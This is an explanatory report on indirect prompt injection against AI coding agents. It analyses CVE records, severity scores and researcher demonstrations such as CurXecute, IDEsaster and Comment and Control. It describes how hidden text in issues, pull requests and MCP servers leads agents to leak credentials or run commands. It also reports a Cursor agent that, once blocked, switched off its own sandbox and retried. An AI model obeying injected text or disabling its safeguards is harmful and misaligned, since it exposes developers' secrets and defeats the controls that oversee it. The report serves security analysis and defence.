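# Prompt injection against AI coding assistants: what CVEs and demonstrations show about real attacks

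## How injected text can turn a coding agent against its user

A coding agent is an AI assistant that reads a software project and can edit its files, run commands or call other services. Developers use these agents in an editor, in a terminal, or in automated workflows that start with no one present. Well-known examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Each combines a large language model, which continues text by predicting what comes next, with ordinary software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

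Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide these tools into three generations: code completion from 2020, chat assistants from 2022, and agents since 2024. The move to agents matters most for security because an agent can act on its own output, whereas a completion tool's bad suggestion did nothing until a person accepted it.

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a language model treats as an instruction. Here the term means only the indirect kind, in which the attacker leaves the text in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. Researchers have made such attacks work against commercial coding agents, and many of the underlying flaws have CVE records, which are public, numbered entries for single vulnerabilities. It is harder to determine how often anyone attacks real developers this way.

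### What a coding agent reads

Coding agents do much of their reading on GitHub, a website where developers keep their projects in folders called repositories. People outside a project can file an "issue" (a bug report or a request), propose a change in a "pull request", or comment on either. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that who writes a text and whose agents read it depend on where it appears. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory page, and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there needs a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Any account holder can write an issue or comment, and the maintainers' own agents read it.

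Some of those agents label and sort new issues. Others review pull requests, and may approve them. Others run inside continuous integration, the automated jobs that build and test code, where they have a command line and can often access passwords or access tokens. Others write the code itself. Nakibly and Babo note that many of these agents start work on an event that any account can trigger, such as the opening of an issue.

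The agent may also see text that the maintainer doesn't. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them.

Plenty of outside text arrives by other routes. Developers download files of coding rules, which the editor gives to the model as standing guidance. Agents fetch web pages and read the output of commands they run, including error logs, which can include text a stranger sent to the program that failed. Many agents also connect to outside tools and data sources through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server can supply data, instruction templates and functions. Anthropic checks the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

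A skill is a downloadable package of instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. Unlike an issue or a web page, a skill is something the user installs so that the agent will follow it. An attacker therefore has to persuade someone to install the skill, rather than just post a comment and wait for an agent to read it.

### What it can do with the developer's permissions

A coding agent needs access to files and tools to be useful. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Your AI, My Shell* that an agent inside a code editor may have the same privileges as the editor, which are roughly those of the developer who opened it. GitLab warns in *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* that agents its tools run on a developer's machine are not in a container and have direct access to system resources. Agents on GitHub commonly have a token that lets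 them act on the repository.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls this situation "ambient authority": an agent can act on any file or service within the limits of its environment just by naming it. The request doesn't record who originated it, so if an outsider's text causes the agent to name the wrong file, the tool opens that file just as it would for the developer. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* lists possible results, among them exposed access tokens, leaked confidential files and code that runs without the user's explicit consent. Leaks are harder to undo than file edits, because a developer cannot recall data that has already left the machine.

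### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the program's own command separately from the surname, so the database never treats the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. The developer's request, the vendor's standing instructions and a stranger's bug report all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully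 preventable.

Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection with the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as voices and a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Engineers fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, which today's models don't have.

Developers can partly protect a model by training it to give more weight to trusted instructions, or by marking outside text so the model can distinguish it more easily. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), such training reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and researchers have tested it mainly on standalone models rather than deployed agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classifies most current approaches as best-effort heuristics and leaves open whether trusted instructions can be fully separated from outside text.

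Coding makes the problem worse because developers often want the agent to follow instructions it finds in the data. For example, they might ask it to "set up this project as the README describes" or "fix the problem described in this issue". An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text couldn't do its job, so the system has to find the instructions and then judge which of them serve the user.

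A model often ignores injected text, and sometimes warns the user about it. But because the boundary is missing, the model may also obey the text, and the probability that it does depends on the model, the wording and the task.

### The six steps of an attack

For an outsider to profit from injected text, six things have to happen:

1. An outsider places text where an agent may come across it.
2. An agent reads the text.
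3. The model follows the text as an instruction.
4. The agent takes an action that its user did not ask for, such as a file edit or a command.
5. Approval prompts, sandboxes and filters fail to stop the action.
6. The attacker gains something.

In an invented example that does little harm, Ana maintains a small program that converts recipe measurements. The owner of a tea shop opens an issue on her project, correctly reporting that the program rounds cups of flour badly. In a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, he asks any AI assistant to list his shop among the project's sponsors (step one). Ana asks her agent to fix the rounding error, and the agent fetches the raw text of the issue, including the hidden request (step two). The model treats the request as part of the job (step three). The agent corrects the rounding and also adds the tea shop to the README (step four). Ana's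 settings let the agent edit project files without asking, and she skims the list of changes, sees that the rounding works and publishes everything (step five). The shop now has a free advertisement on a page that cooks visit (step six).

The attack could have failed at any step. Ana might have fixed the bug by hand, the model might have ignored the request, or Ana might have read the changes more slowly. A sandbox would not have helped, because the README is inside the folder where the agent is supposed to work. An attack that steals a password instead of placing an advertisement follows the same steps, but step five is harder because the agent must reach a secret and then send it somewhere, and a good sandbox can block either action.

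### Controls and where they break the chain

Some controls act early. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, never receives comments from people without write access to the repository. GitHub also removes HTML comments from issues before passing them to the agent, and this would have stopped the tea seller at step two. At step five, GitHub requires a person to review and merge the agent's work.

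Most of the other controls also belong to step five, and they are of two kinds. Visual Studio Code's documentation page *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approval, which determines whether an action can run without the user's confirmation, from sandboxing, which limits the resources a process can reach once it runs. Both have gaps. Visual Studio Code's sandbox, for example, does not cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and turning it on does not by itself block network access. Codex starts with stricter settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its commands run without network access by default, and the agent must ask before it goes online or edits files outside the project.

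Approval prompts depend on the user paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts they see. Most of these prompts presumably concern harmless actions, so the figure does not mean that 93% of attacks would get through. But people who approve nearly every prompt could easily stop reading them.

Partly for this reason, vendors have been moving away from asking users to approve each action. In an auto-approve mode, the agent runs some or all actions without asking each time. Claude Code now normally starts interactive sessions in such a mode, with a second model reviewing actions in the user's place, though Anthropic states that this does not guarantee safety. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar setup, the recommended default since May 2026, in which trusted calls run at once, other commands run in a sandbox where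 possible, and a classifier judges the rest. Cursor also offers a mode called Run Everything, which has neither sandbox nor classifier. Its cloud agents, which run on a dedicated machine, never ask for approval. Cursor's *Agent Security* calls the run modes best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary.

The approval setting matters when interpreting test results. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume in their experiments that the developer has allowed the agent to run commands without confirmation. They defend this assumption as common practice, and vendors' newer defaults lend it some support. But "auto-approving" can describe both an agent that runs every command and one that runs only the commands a classifier allows. An attack that works on the first may fail on the second, so a success rate from one setting does not apply to the other.

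### Vulnerable, demonstrated, exposed, attempted, exploited

Writers on security use these five words for quite different claims, and news coverage tends to run them together. The tea shop keeps them apart:

| Word | What it claims | Steps concerned | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Under some conditions, a product lets injected text through to an unwanted action | Three to five, as a possibility | The agent can follow text in an issue and edit the README unasked |
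| Demonstrated | Researchers made the attack work in order to show that it is possible | One to five, sometimes six, with the researchers as attacker | A tester copies the project and gets a sponsor added to the copy |
| Exposed | Systems exist whose configuration would let the attack reach them | Two and five, as a matter of settings | Other projects run the same agent on strangers' issues with the same settings |
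| Attempted | Someone placed text meant to turn another party's agent against that party | One | The tea seller posts his issue |
| Exploited | The attack worked on a real target | All six | The advertisement appears on Ana's page |

Exposure is the number of systems configured so that an attack could reach them. It can be very large even if nobody has attempted an attack. It can also be zero despite many attempts, for example if someone posts hidden instructions all over GitHub for an agent that nobody runs.

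Attempted attacks are hard to recognise because their wording alone isn't enough to identify them. Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim. A project can configure its own agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is carrying out an attack. Owners who plant hostile text in their own repositories to test their own agents are not attacking anyone.

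Field exploitation is the use of a flaw against a real target by someone other than a researcher or an authorised tester. A researcher who takes over an agent on a test account has found something important, but a test account is not a real target. A criminal who hides text in an issue has a real target, but has not used the flaw while the text remains unread. The attacker's gain can be small or delayed, so a stolen token counts even if the thief has not used it.

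Researchers can test steps three to five themselves by writing the text, making sure an agent reads it, choosing the settings and counting what happens. Steps one and two depend on people they do not control, and step six depends on what those people want. Suppose a test finds that an agent does as the injected text asks in half of all trials. If agents with the same settings read every such text that strangers place in a year, ten texts would lead to about five unwanted actions and a million would lead to about half a million. The test result would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show on its own how often the full chain occurs. Nakibly and Babo make a similar complaint about earlier work on GitHub, which relied mostly on benchmarks and demonstrations and so left open whether people plant such instructions in live projects at all.

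## What a CVE record certifies, and which findings get one

A CVE record is a claim that certain versions of a product let someone do harm under certain conditions. In the case of Ana and the tea seller, it would support the word "vulnerable" but none of the other four. News reports often quote a CVE number and its severity score as though they established more, but whoever writes the record has to prove rather little.

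### Who assigns the numbers, and on what evidence

The CVE Program is a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed security flaws. It authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign CVE numbers and write the records. Many CNAs are vendors that assign numbers to flaws in their own products. Others are research firms, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. Google Cloud assigned a number to a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, while GitHub has assigned numbers to flaws in Cursor and Claude Code, which other companies make.

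Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the CNA whose remit best fits the flaw gets the first chance to assign a number. This CNA is often the product's supplier. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the number. But a researcher with an unpublished flaw has to open a formal dispute if the supplier's CNA decides that there is no vulnerability. Suppliers have an interest in being the first to decide. In a message to the CVE Board's mailing list, preserved by The Mail Archive, one writer urged every company to become a CNA so that it can "control the message".

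A CVE number requires little proof. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should assign one when it has "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within its scope. The flaw need not have harmed anyone, and the CNA should not wait for a fix. If it cannot decide after an honest effort, it should assign the number anyway, so that people debating the flaw can refer to it by the same identifier. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the record later.

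The rules define a vulnerability partly by harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and partly as a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy". CNAs may not refuse a CVE number merely because a product uses AI. They should normally treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, but not a well-documented setting that an authorised user has chosen to change. An attack that works only after a developer switches on Cursor's Run Everything mode would therefore be a poor candidate for a CVE.

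CNAs should not assign a CVE ID just because someone can bypass an "inherently imperfect" defence, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or incorrectly implemented. Training a model to ignore injected text looks like such a defence, and so do the run modes that Cursor describes as best-effort guardrails.

Rules of this kind would help explain why CNAs rarely assign a CVE ID solely because a model followed instructions from an untrusted source. In the published records, the IDs are assigned to flaws in the ordinary software around the model, such as an approval check or a sandbox that failed to limit the damage. The August 2026 edition does not apply retroactively, so earlier editions governed the older records.

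### What the severity score measures

Most records carry a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST owns and manages. The Base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage it allows. In version 4.0, the scorer states whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on particular conditions at the target, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do anything. The scorer also rates the possible damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems.

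None of these entries records whether an attack has occurred. Version 4.0 has a separate metric for that, Exploit Maturity. By the specification's definition, reproduced in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, it measures how likely an attack is, based on the state of exploit techniques, the availability of exploit code and reports of real exploitation. A scorer can enter "attacked", "proof of concept" or "unreported", and either of the last two can lower the score.

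Scorers often leave the Exploit Maturity metric blank. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the calculation then uses the most severe value rather than "unreported". Until someone fills in the metric, a flaw that nobody has tried to exploit therefore gets the same score as an otherwise identical flaw that criminals are exploiting.

Two US government bodies add their own information. The cybersecurity agency CISA attaches a short assessment to many records. One field covers exploitation and can read "none", "poc" (for a public proof of concept) or "active". That field is separate from CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities with known exploitation. The standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists every CVE record and used to add a severity score to each. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would no longer routinely score records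 that the CNA had already scored. According to the NVD, its analysts assume the worst case when they lack details. The same flaw can therefore have two or three different scores, and headlines can quote the highest.

### One record field by field: CVE-2025-54135

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to run commands on a developer's machine through Cursor, and named it CurXecute. GitHub published the record on 5 August, as the CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025). Its main entries are these:

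| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assigner | GitHub | GitHub, not Cursor, wrote the record |
| Affected versions | Below 1.3.9 | Later versions contain the fix |
| Weakness type | Command injection; use of functionality from an untrusted source | Both are long-standing categories of software error |
| Attack vector and complexity | Network; high | A remote attacker can do it, but not easily |
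| Privileges and user interaction | Low; none | The attacker needs some access, and the user need not help |
| Impact | High for confidentiality, integrity and availability | The attacker can read, change and destroy |
| CVSS 3.1 Base score | 8.6 | "High", one band below "critical" |
| CISA's exploitation field | None | CISA knew of no exploitation on 5 August 2025 |

According to GitHub's description, the flaw was in an approval check. Cursor's agent could write files inside the project without asking, but it needed the user's approval to edit an existing hidden settings file. It did not need approval to create a new one. One such file controls which MCP servers Cursor uses, so an agent that created it could cause a program to run without the user's approval.

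For the attack to work, the settings file must not exist yet, the attacker has to get the agent to read their text, and the model has to follow it. GitHub's description assumes that an attacker can add an indirect prompt injection to the chain. Of the six steps in an attack, the record covers the fourth and fifth, where the agent acts and the controls fail, and assumes the first three have succeeded. It doesn't describe what an attacker would gain in practice.

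Aim Labs did carry out the earlier steps, in a setup of its own. In the scenario SC Media (2025) describes, the user has connected Cursor to the workplace chat service Slack, the attacker posts in a public channel that Cursor can read, and the user asks for a summary of messages. Aim Labs also claimed that a suggested edit took effect on disk even if the user rejected it. If so, the flaw was broader than the one in the CVE record, which covers only creating a new file without approval.

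GitHub entered "none" for user interaction even though somebody has to ask for the summary. Presumably it regarded an ordinary request to the agent as normal use of the product rather than help for the attacker. That choice is defensible, but not all scorers make it, and it affects the score.

The published scores differ in other ways too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 8.5 where GitHub has 8.6. The CVSS 3.1 formula gives 8.5 for the values GitHub entered, so the extra tenth seems to be a slip or a software quirk. NVD gave the flaw 9.8, as reproduced in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135*, because it judged that the attack had low complexity and needed no privileges. NVD and GitHub agreed that a successful attacker could do serious damage but disagreed about how much has to go right first, which is the hard part to judge with injection.

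Sources differ on which version of Cursor fixed the flaw. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025) gives version 1.3, released on 29 July, about three weeks after Aim Labs reported the flaw. The CVE record and Tenable, a security company, give 1.3.9. Anyone checking an old installation should use the later number.

CISA entered "none" for exploitation about 14 hours after GitHub published the record. The Hacker News had reported the attack four days before CISA made that entry, so CISA evidently didn't count Aim Labs' account as a public proof of concept. For the three 2026 records discussed next, CISA again entered "none", between 15 and 31 minutes after publication. An assessment made that quickly can reflect only what people knew that day, so it isn't evidence that nobody attacked in the following months.

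Tenable's page also covers a sibling flaw, CVE-2025-54136, though the two problems are quite different. Once a developer had approved an MCP server, Cursor kept trusting that server's name even if someone later changed what the entry did. A malicious contributor to a shared project could exploit this without deceiving a model.

### Three records from June 2026

The Cursor flaw CVE-2026-50548 is a sandbox escape. Cursor ran the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox that let them write to their working directory. Before version 3.0, the agent could set that directory to a sensitive location outside the project. In the CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), GitHub classifies this as path traversal, a type of programming mistake much older than language models.

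GitHub's description attributes the attack to a "malicious agent" and doesn't mention prompt injection. Injected text can make an agent malicious, but an agent that had misunderstood its task could trigger the flaw just as easily. GitHub scored the flaw 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, with no special conditions and no user interaction required. In effect, GitHub scored it as if the agent were already misbehaving, so the 9.3 doesn't reflect how hard it is to make the agent misbehave.

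NIST gave a higher score, 9.8, under the older CVSS 3.1, according to Mittelstandcafe (2026), a German site that carried an analysis of these records by the company Provimedia. The two versions of CVSS use different formulas, so the higher score doesn't mean that NIST had found something worse. Both scores fall in the "critical" band. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, last modified the day after publication, still had no NIST score under version 4.0.

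GitHub treated injection differently in a Claude Code record it had published two days earlier, CVE-2026-54316 (CVE Program, *Claude Code*, 2026). GitHub states there outright that reliable exploitation required the ability to get untrusted content into the model's context. The flaw was in Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which normally asks for permission. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face in advance, and because anyone can publish AI models there, the approval extended to pages under an attacker's control. Requests to those pages could serve as a covert channel for files or command output.

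This time GitHub also counted that condition in the score. It marked the attack as depending on circumstances at the target and on passive involvement by the user, and scored it 6.0, or "medium". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists a draft score of 5.3 and high attack complexity. The Claude Code flaw scored lower than Cursor's 9.3 partly because it could leak data but not alter or destroy it. The rest of the gap comes from the injection, which both attacks need but which was counted as an obstacle only in the 6.0 score.

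The Gemini CLI record is the most likely of the three to mislead, because it has the maximum score of 10.0. Google had published an advisory two months earlier, on 24 April 2026, which is listed in the GitHub Advisory Database as *Gemini CLI* (2026). It covers two flaws, both limited to automated use with no one present. In that mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. If the folder held a stranger's pull request, the stranger could supply settings that ran code without the model reading anything.

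The other flaw in the advisory does involve injection. Developers could give Gemini CLI a list of permitted commands, and Google recommended a strict list for workflows that sort issues submitted by strangers. In auto-approve mode, Gemini CLI did not enforce the list's detailed restrictions and would run commands the developer had meant to exclude. A workflow with a strict list could therefore still run an attacker's command if the model followed instructions in an issue.

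Google Cloud reserved CVE-2026-12537 only on 17 June and published it a week later as *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (CVE Program, 2026). Its description covers the malicious settings file but not the command list. The advisory's prompt injection finding concerns the command list, so it is a mistake to cite this CVE as a 10.0 for prompt injection.

The 10.0 is a Base score. Google Cloud left Exploit Maturity as "not defined", so the calculation used the worst-case value. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) also lists a score of 7.8 for the same flaw under the older version of CVSS, and Action1's *CVE-2026-12537* shows that the 7.8 is based on a "local" attack vector. Whoever chose "local" perhaps reasoned that the malicious file has to be on the machine first. Google Cloud chose "network", and a stranger can send the file in a pull request. The April advisory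 also used the older version and reached 10.0, so the change of formula cannot account for the whole difference.

### IDEsaster: the same behaviour, with and without a number

The largest single batch of these findings came from Ari Marzouk, a researcher who spent six months testing AI-assisted code editors. The Hacker News reported in December 2025 that he had disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE numbers, under the collective name IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a full-featured code editor.) The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said the attacks worked on every AI editor he tested.

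Marzouk's attacks combine injected text, a tool the agent may use without asking, and a legitimate feature of the editor. The use of an editor feature distinguishes them from findings like CurXecute, where the attacker changes the agent's own configuration. Editors have long been able to fetch a file's format definition from the web, for example, or start a helper program named in their settings. Vendors regarded these features as safe because they had been there for years and a human operated them. Marzouk argues that they stop being safe when an agent that reads strangers' text can also operate them, and that vendors had left the old editor out of their threat models.

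The Hacker News listed three patterns and how each vendor had dealt with them:

| What the injected text makes the agent do | Numbered | Not numbered |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sensitive file, then write another file that makes the editor send the contents out | Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Junie (CVE-2025-58335), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097) | GitHub Copilot and Kiro; Claude Code, which got a security warning |
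| Change the editor's settings so that it runs an attacker's program | Cursor (CVE-2025-54130), GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53536), Zed (CVE-2025-55012) | Claude Code, which got a security warning |
| Change the settings of a whole workspace, to the same end | Cursor (CVE-2025-61590), GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-64660), Roo Code (CVE-2025-58372) | None listed |

Marzouk reported the behaviour in the first two rows in Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code, but the vendors dealt with it differently. A search for CVE numbers alone would wrongly suggest that the leak in the top row affected Cursor but not Copilot, and that Claude Code had neither problem. Treatment can differ even within one product, since Copilot has CVE numbers for the two attacks that run code but none for the leak.

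A vendor may have a legitimate reason to publish a security warning instead of a CVE record. The current CVE rules allow a CNA to decide that a default setting is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. If a vendor documents a danger, behavior that would otherwise break a security promise can fall outside what the vendor promised. The warning makes the developer's files safer only if the developer reads it and acts on it.

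Finding the weakness in every product tested is strong evidence that it lies in a common design rather than one company's carelessness, and the 24 CVE numbers mean that CNAs found reasonable evidence for most of the individual flaws. But Marzouk chose the products and wrote the injected text himself. The two patterns that run code also work only if the agent can write files without approval. The Hacker News notes that the products allowed this by default for files inside the workspace, so this condition is common. No CVE record contains a figure for how often a model would obey such text from a stranger.

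### What a count of CVEs counts

Anyone can search the CVE list by product, which makes it tempting to rank products' safety by their totals. Provimedia, the company behind the Mittelstandcafe text, searched the NVD on 29 September 2026 and found 15 entries for Claude Code and 10 for Cursor with 2026 CVE numbers. Provimedia has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a checking package for users of AI coding tools, but it did describe its method. It counted published entries that name the tool itself as the affected product, regardless of who reported the flaw, and left out withdrawn entries. It included Cursor's cloud agent but excluded Claude Desktop and the version of Claude Code that runs as a GitHub workflow. A second search, of the CVE Program's own list by vendor and product name, produced the same entries.

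Provimedia probably didn't miss much, since it searched twice, but it ran both searches itself, and the totals depend on its choices. For example, they leave out the GitHub workflow version of Claude Code, which is especially relevant to injection because such workflows often read text from strangers.

Several of the entries do not involve prompt injection. CVE-2026-63093, for example, describes a flaw in one version of Cursor for Windows. When a developer opened a project, the editor would run a program from the project's main folder if it had the right name. An attacker only needs the developer to open a rigged project, and no model is involved. The security company Mindgard found the flaw and VulnCheck, another security company, assigned the CVE number, so it is not among the advisories that Cursor publishes through GitHub.

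Two of the Claude Code entries matter mainly on computers that several people share. In CVE-2026-35603, Claude Code on Windows loaded a settings file without checking who owned it, so another user of the machine could plant one. In CVE-2026-46406, it saved responses where any local user could read them. CVE-2025-61260, which The Hacker News mentions alongside IDEsaster, is a similar flaw in OpenAI's Codex, which ran commands from a project's configuration at startup without asking. All these flaws deserve fixing, but none is evidence about how well a model resists injected text.

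CVE totals also depend on the rules for splitting and merging flaws. CNAs should assign separate numbers to flaws that a supplier could fix independently, and to the same flaw in products that do not share code. Under these rules, the three IDEsaster patterns in the table above account for ten numbers. Cursor's version 3.0 fixed at least three separately numbered flaws: the working-directory escape, another sandbox flaw described in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), and CVE-2026-48124, described in Exploit Intel's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration*. Either a malicious project or a file created by the agent could use CVE-2026-48124 to trigger commands without approval, so whether it counts as an injection flaw depends on how the attacker gets in. By contrast, Google's April advisory covered two flaws, but the CVE record that links to it describes one.

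A rising CVE count for coding assistants may reflect little more than the growth in CVE submissions of all kinds. NIST reports that total submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that the first three months of 2026 ran nearly a third above the same period a year earlier. Coding agents are also newer and more popular than most software, which attracts researchers. A vendor that invites reports and publishes every fix will accumulate more entries than one that patches quietly, even if its product is safer. Provimedia acknowledges that the number of entries is a poor measure of a tool's security as long as vendors do not all report flaws in the same way. It could not make a comparable second count for Copilot, Codex and Gemini CLI because the vendors do not keep all their advisories in one place.

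### Fixed without a number: OpenCode

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent from the company Anomaly, has more than 218,000 stars on GitHub, roughly equivalent to bookmarks. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Pillar Security found a flaw in its Windows versions and told Anomaly privately at the end of August 2026. When OpenCode logged in to a malicious remote MCP server, the server could run code on the developer's machine with no further action by the developer. Here too the flaw was in the ordinary software, and the attack did not require the model to follow any instruction. OpenCode passed a web address from the server to a Windows command shell without making it safe first.

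Anomaly replied a month later that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". It fixed the flaw anyway, on 28 September, without a CVE number or a security advisory. Pillar Security published its findings on 19 October and argued that the flaw deserved a score of 9.8. Pillar mainly objected that companies find out-of-date software with scanners that look up CVE numbers, so a fix without a number leaves them unaware that they need to update.

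Anomaly's position has some merit, because a developer chooses which MCP servers to connect, and nobody can design a tool to withstand everything its user might deliberately connect to it. But a developer who connects to a remote server for data has not obviously agreed to let that server run programs. The CVE rules give no special weight to a supplier's own threat model, and their definition also covers implicit policies. A user could reasonably suppose that logging in to a service will not give it control of their computer. Now that the flaw is public, a refusal by the responsible CNA would no longer be final, because the supervising body would have to make its own decision.

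### Rejected as outside the threat model: the embedded browsers

In October 2026, the company Forever Security published findings on the web browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. Browsers normally stop web pages from reading the computer's files or running commands. The vendors had relaxed some of these restrictions so that an assistant could preview a project or read a page, and Forever found that each product had relaxed a restriction it should have kept. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that in Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop, a single file in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk, including passwords and access keys, after one click by the developer.

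Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports, citing Workspace Trust, the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder before the tool works in it. Presumably, they reasoned that a developer who trusts a project will often run its code, which could steal the same files without any flaw in the browser. They would then see the flaw as giving an attacker no access that the developer hadn't already granted.

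Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, answered that users have no real choice. He told Help Net Security that an assistant is unusable in a folder it does not trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and the prompt therefore provides "zero protection to the user". He gave no figures, but Anthropic's figure for how readily Claude Code users accept approval prompts makes his claim easy to believe, though those prompts cover single actions rather than whole projects. A further objection, which he did not raise, is that people look at projects they don't intend to run, and clicking on what appears to be a financial report is not consent to execute code.

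Anthropic declined the report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted as valid a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Without both reports, it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic judged the same evidence differently or Noma had shown something more. OpenAI had not replied to Forever's report of 27 July. Codex and Visual Studio Code still had no fix on 29 October.

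Of the five findings, the one in Cursor is the clearest case of prompt injection. A web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer had to approve it with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Forever acknowledges that the attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever disclosed it, but never replied to the researchers. GitHub had already fixed a flaw that let Copilot's browser display a false web address when Forever filed its report. Help Net Security's account gives no CVE number for any of the five findings.

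## What researchers' demonstrations establish

CVE records for injection flaws are mostly written on the assumption that a model will obey a stranger's text, but researchers who demonstrate an attack have to get a model to do it. One success is enough to show that a coding agent can, for example, leak a key because of a comment on GitHub.

A successful demonstration proves only that the attack works under the conditions tested. To judge whether it could work elsewhere, a reader needs to know what access the attacker started with, what the user had to do, how freely the agent could act and which model it used. The reader also needs to know the number of attempts, because a video of a successful attack doesn't show whether it took one try or fifty.

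### Comments that extracted keys from automated workflows

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", which he developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three agents run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs.

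The attacker needs almost no access to begin with. Guan explains in the opening of his post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, that outside contributors write the pull requests and issues these agents read, while the stolen credentials belong to the project. According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, the injected text was in a pull request's title for Claude Code, in an issue and its comments for Gemini CLI, and in an issue's body, including a hidden comment, for Copilot.

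The first two agents posted the keys as comments, and Copilot put them in a commit, which is a saved change to the project's files. The attacker could collect the keys on GitHub without running a server. A sandbox that blocked unfamiliar internet addresses would not have prevented this, because these agents must be able to write to GitHub to work.

Guan's attack on Claude Code needed no help from a user, because the workflow ran once he opened the pull request. Copilot's agent normally starts when someone with access to the project assigns it an issue, so an attacker probably has to wait for a maintainer to do that.

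The pull request attack also depends on how the project has set up its workflow. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub does not by default expose a project's secrets to pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of the project. A stranger can therefore steal secrets this way only if the maintainers have chosen a setup that makes them available to such pull requests, and Guan's test doesn't show how many have.

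Elad Meged of Novee Security ran a similar attack against the vendors' own repositories, in the configurations they ship by default. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets. If Anthropic's own engineers left the workflow for Claude Code exposed, some ordinary maintainers probably left theirs exposed too.

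Anthropic fixed each problem Meged reported and paid him a bounty for it, and he studied each fix to see where to look next. By the final round, he was recovering secrets without the agent connecting to an attacker's server. Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism" and that the flaws were in the software around the model. One part approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output because that was the default. Each step was reasonable on its own, but together they leaked a secret. Meged also found the unenforced command list in Gemini CLI that Google disclosed in its April advisory.

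All three vendors paid bounties for Guan's findings, but none issued a CVE number or an advisory, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register.

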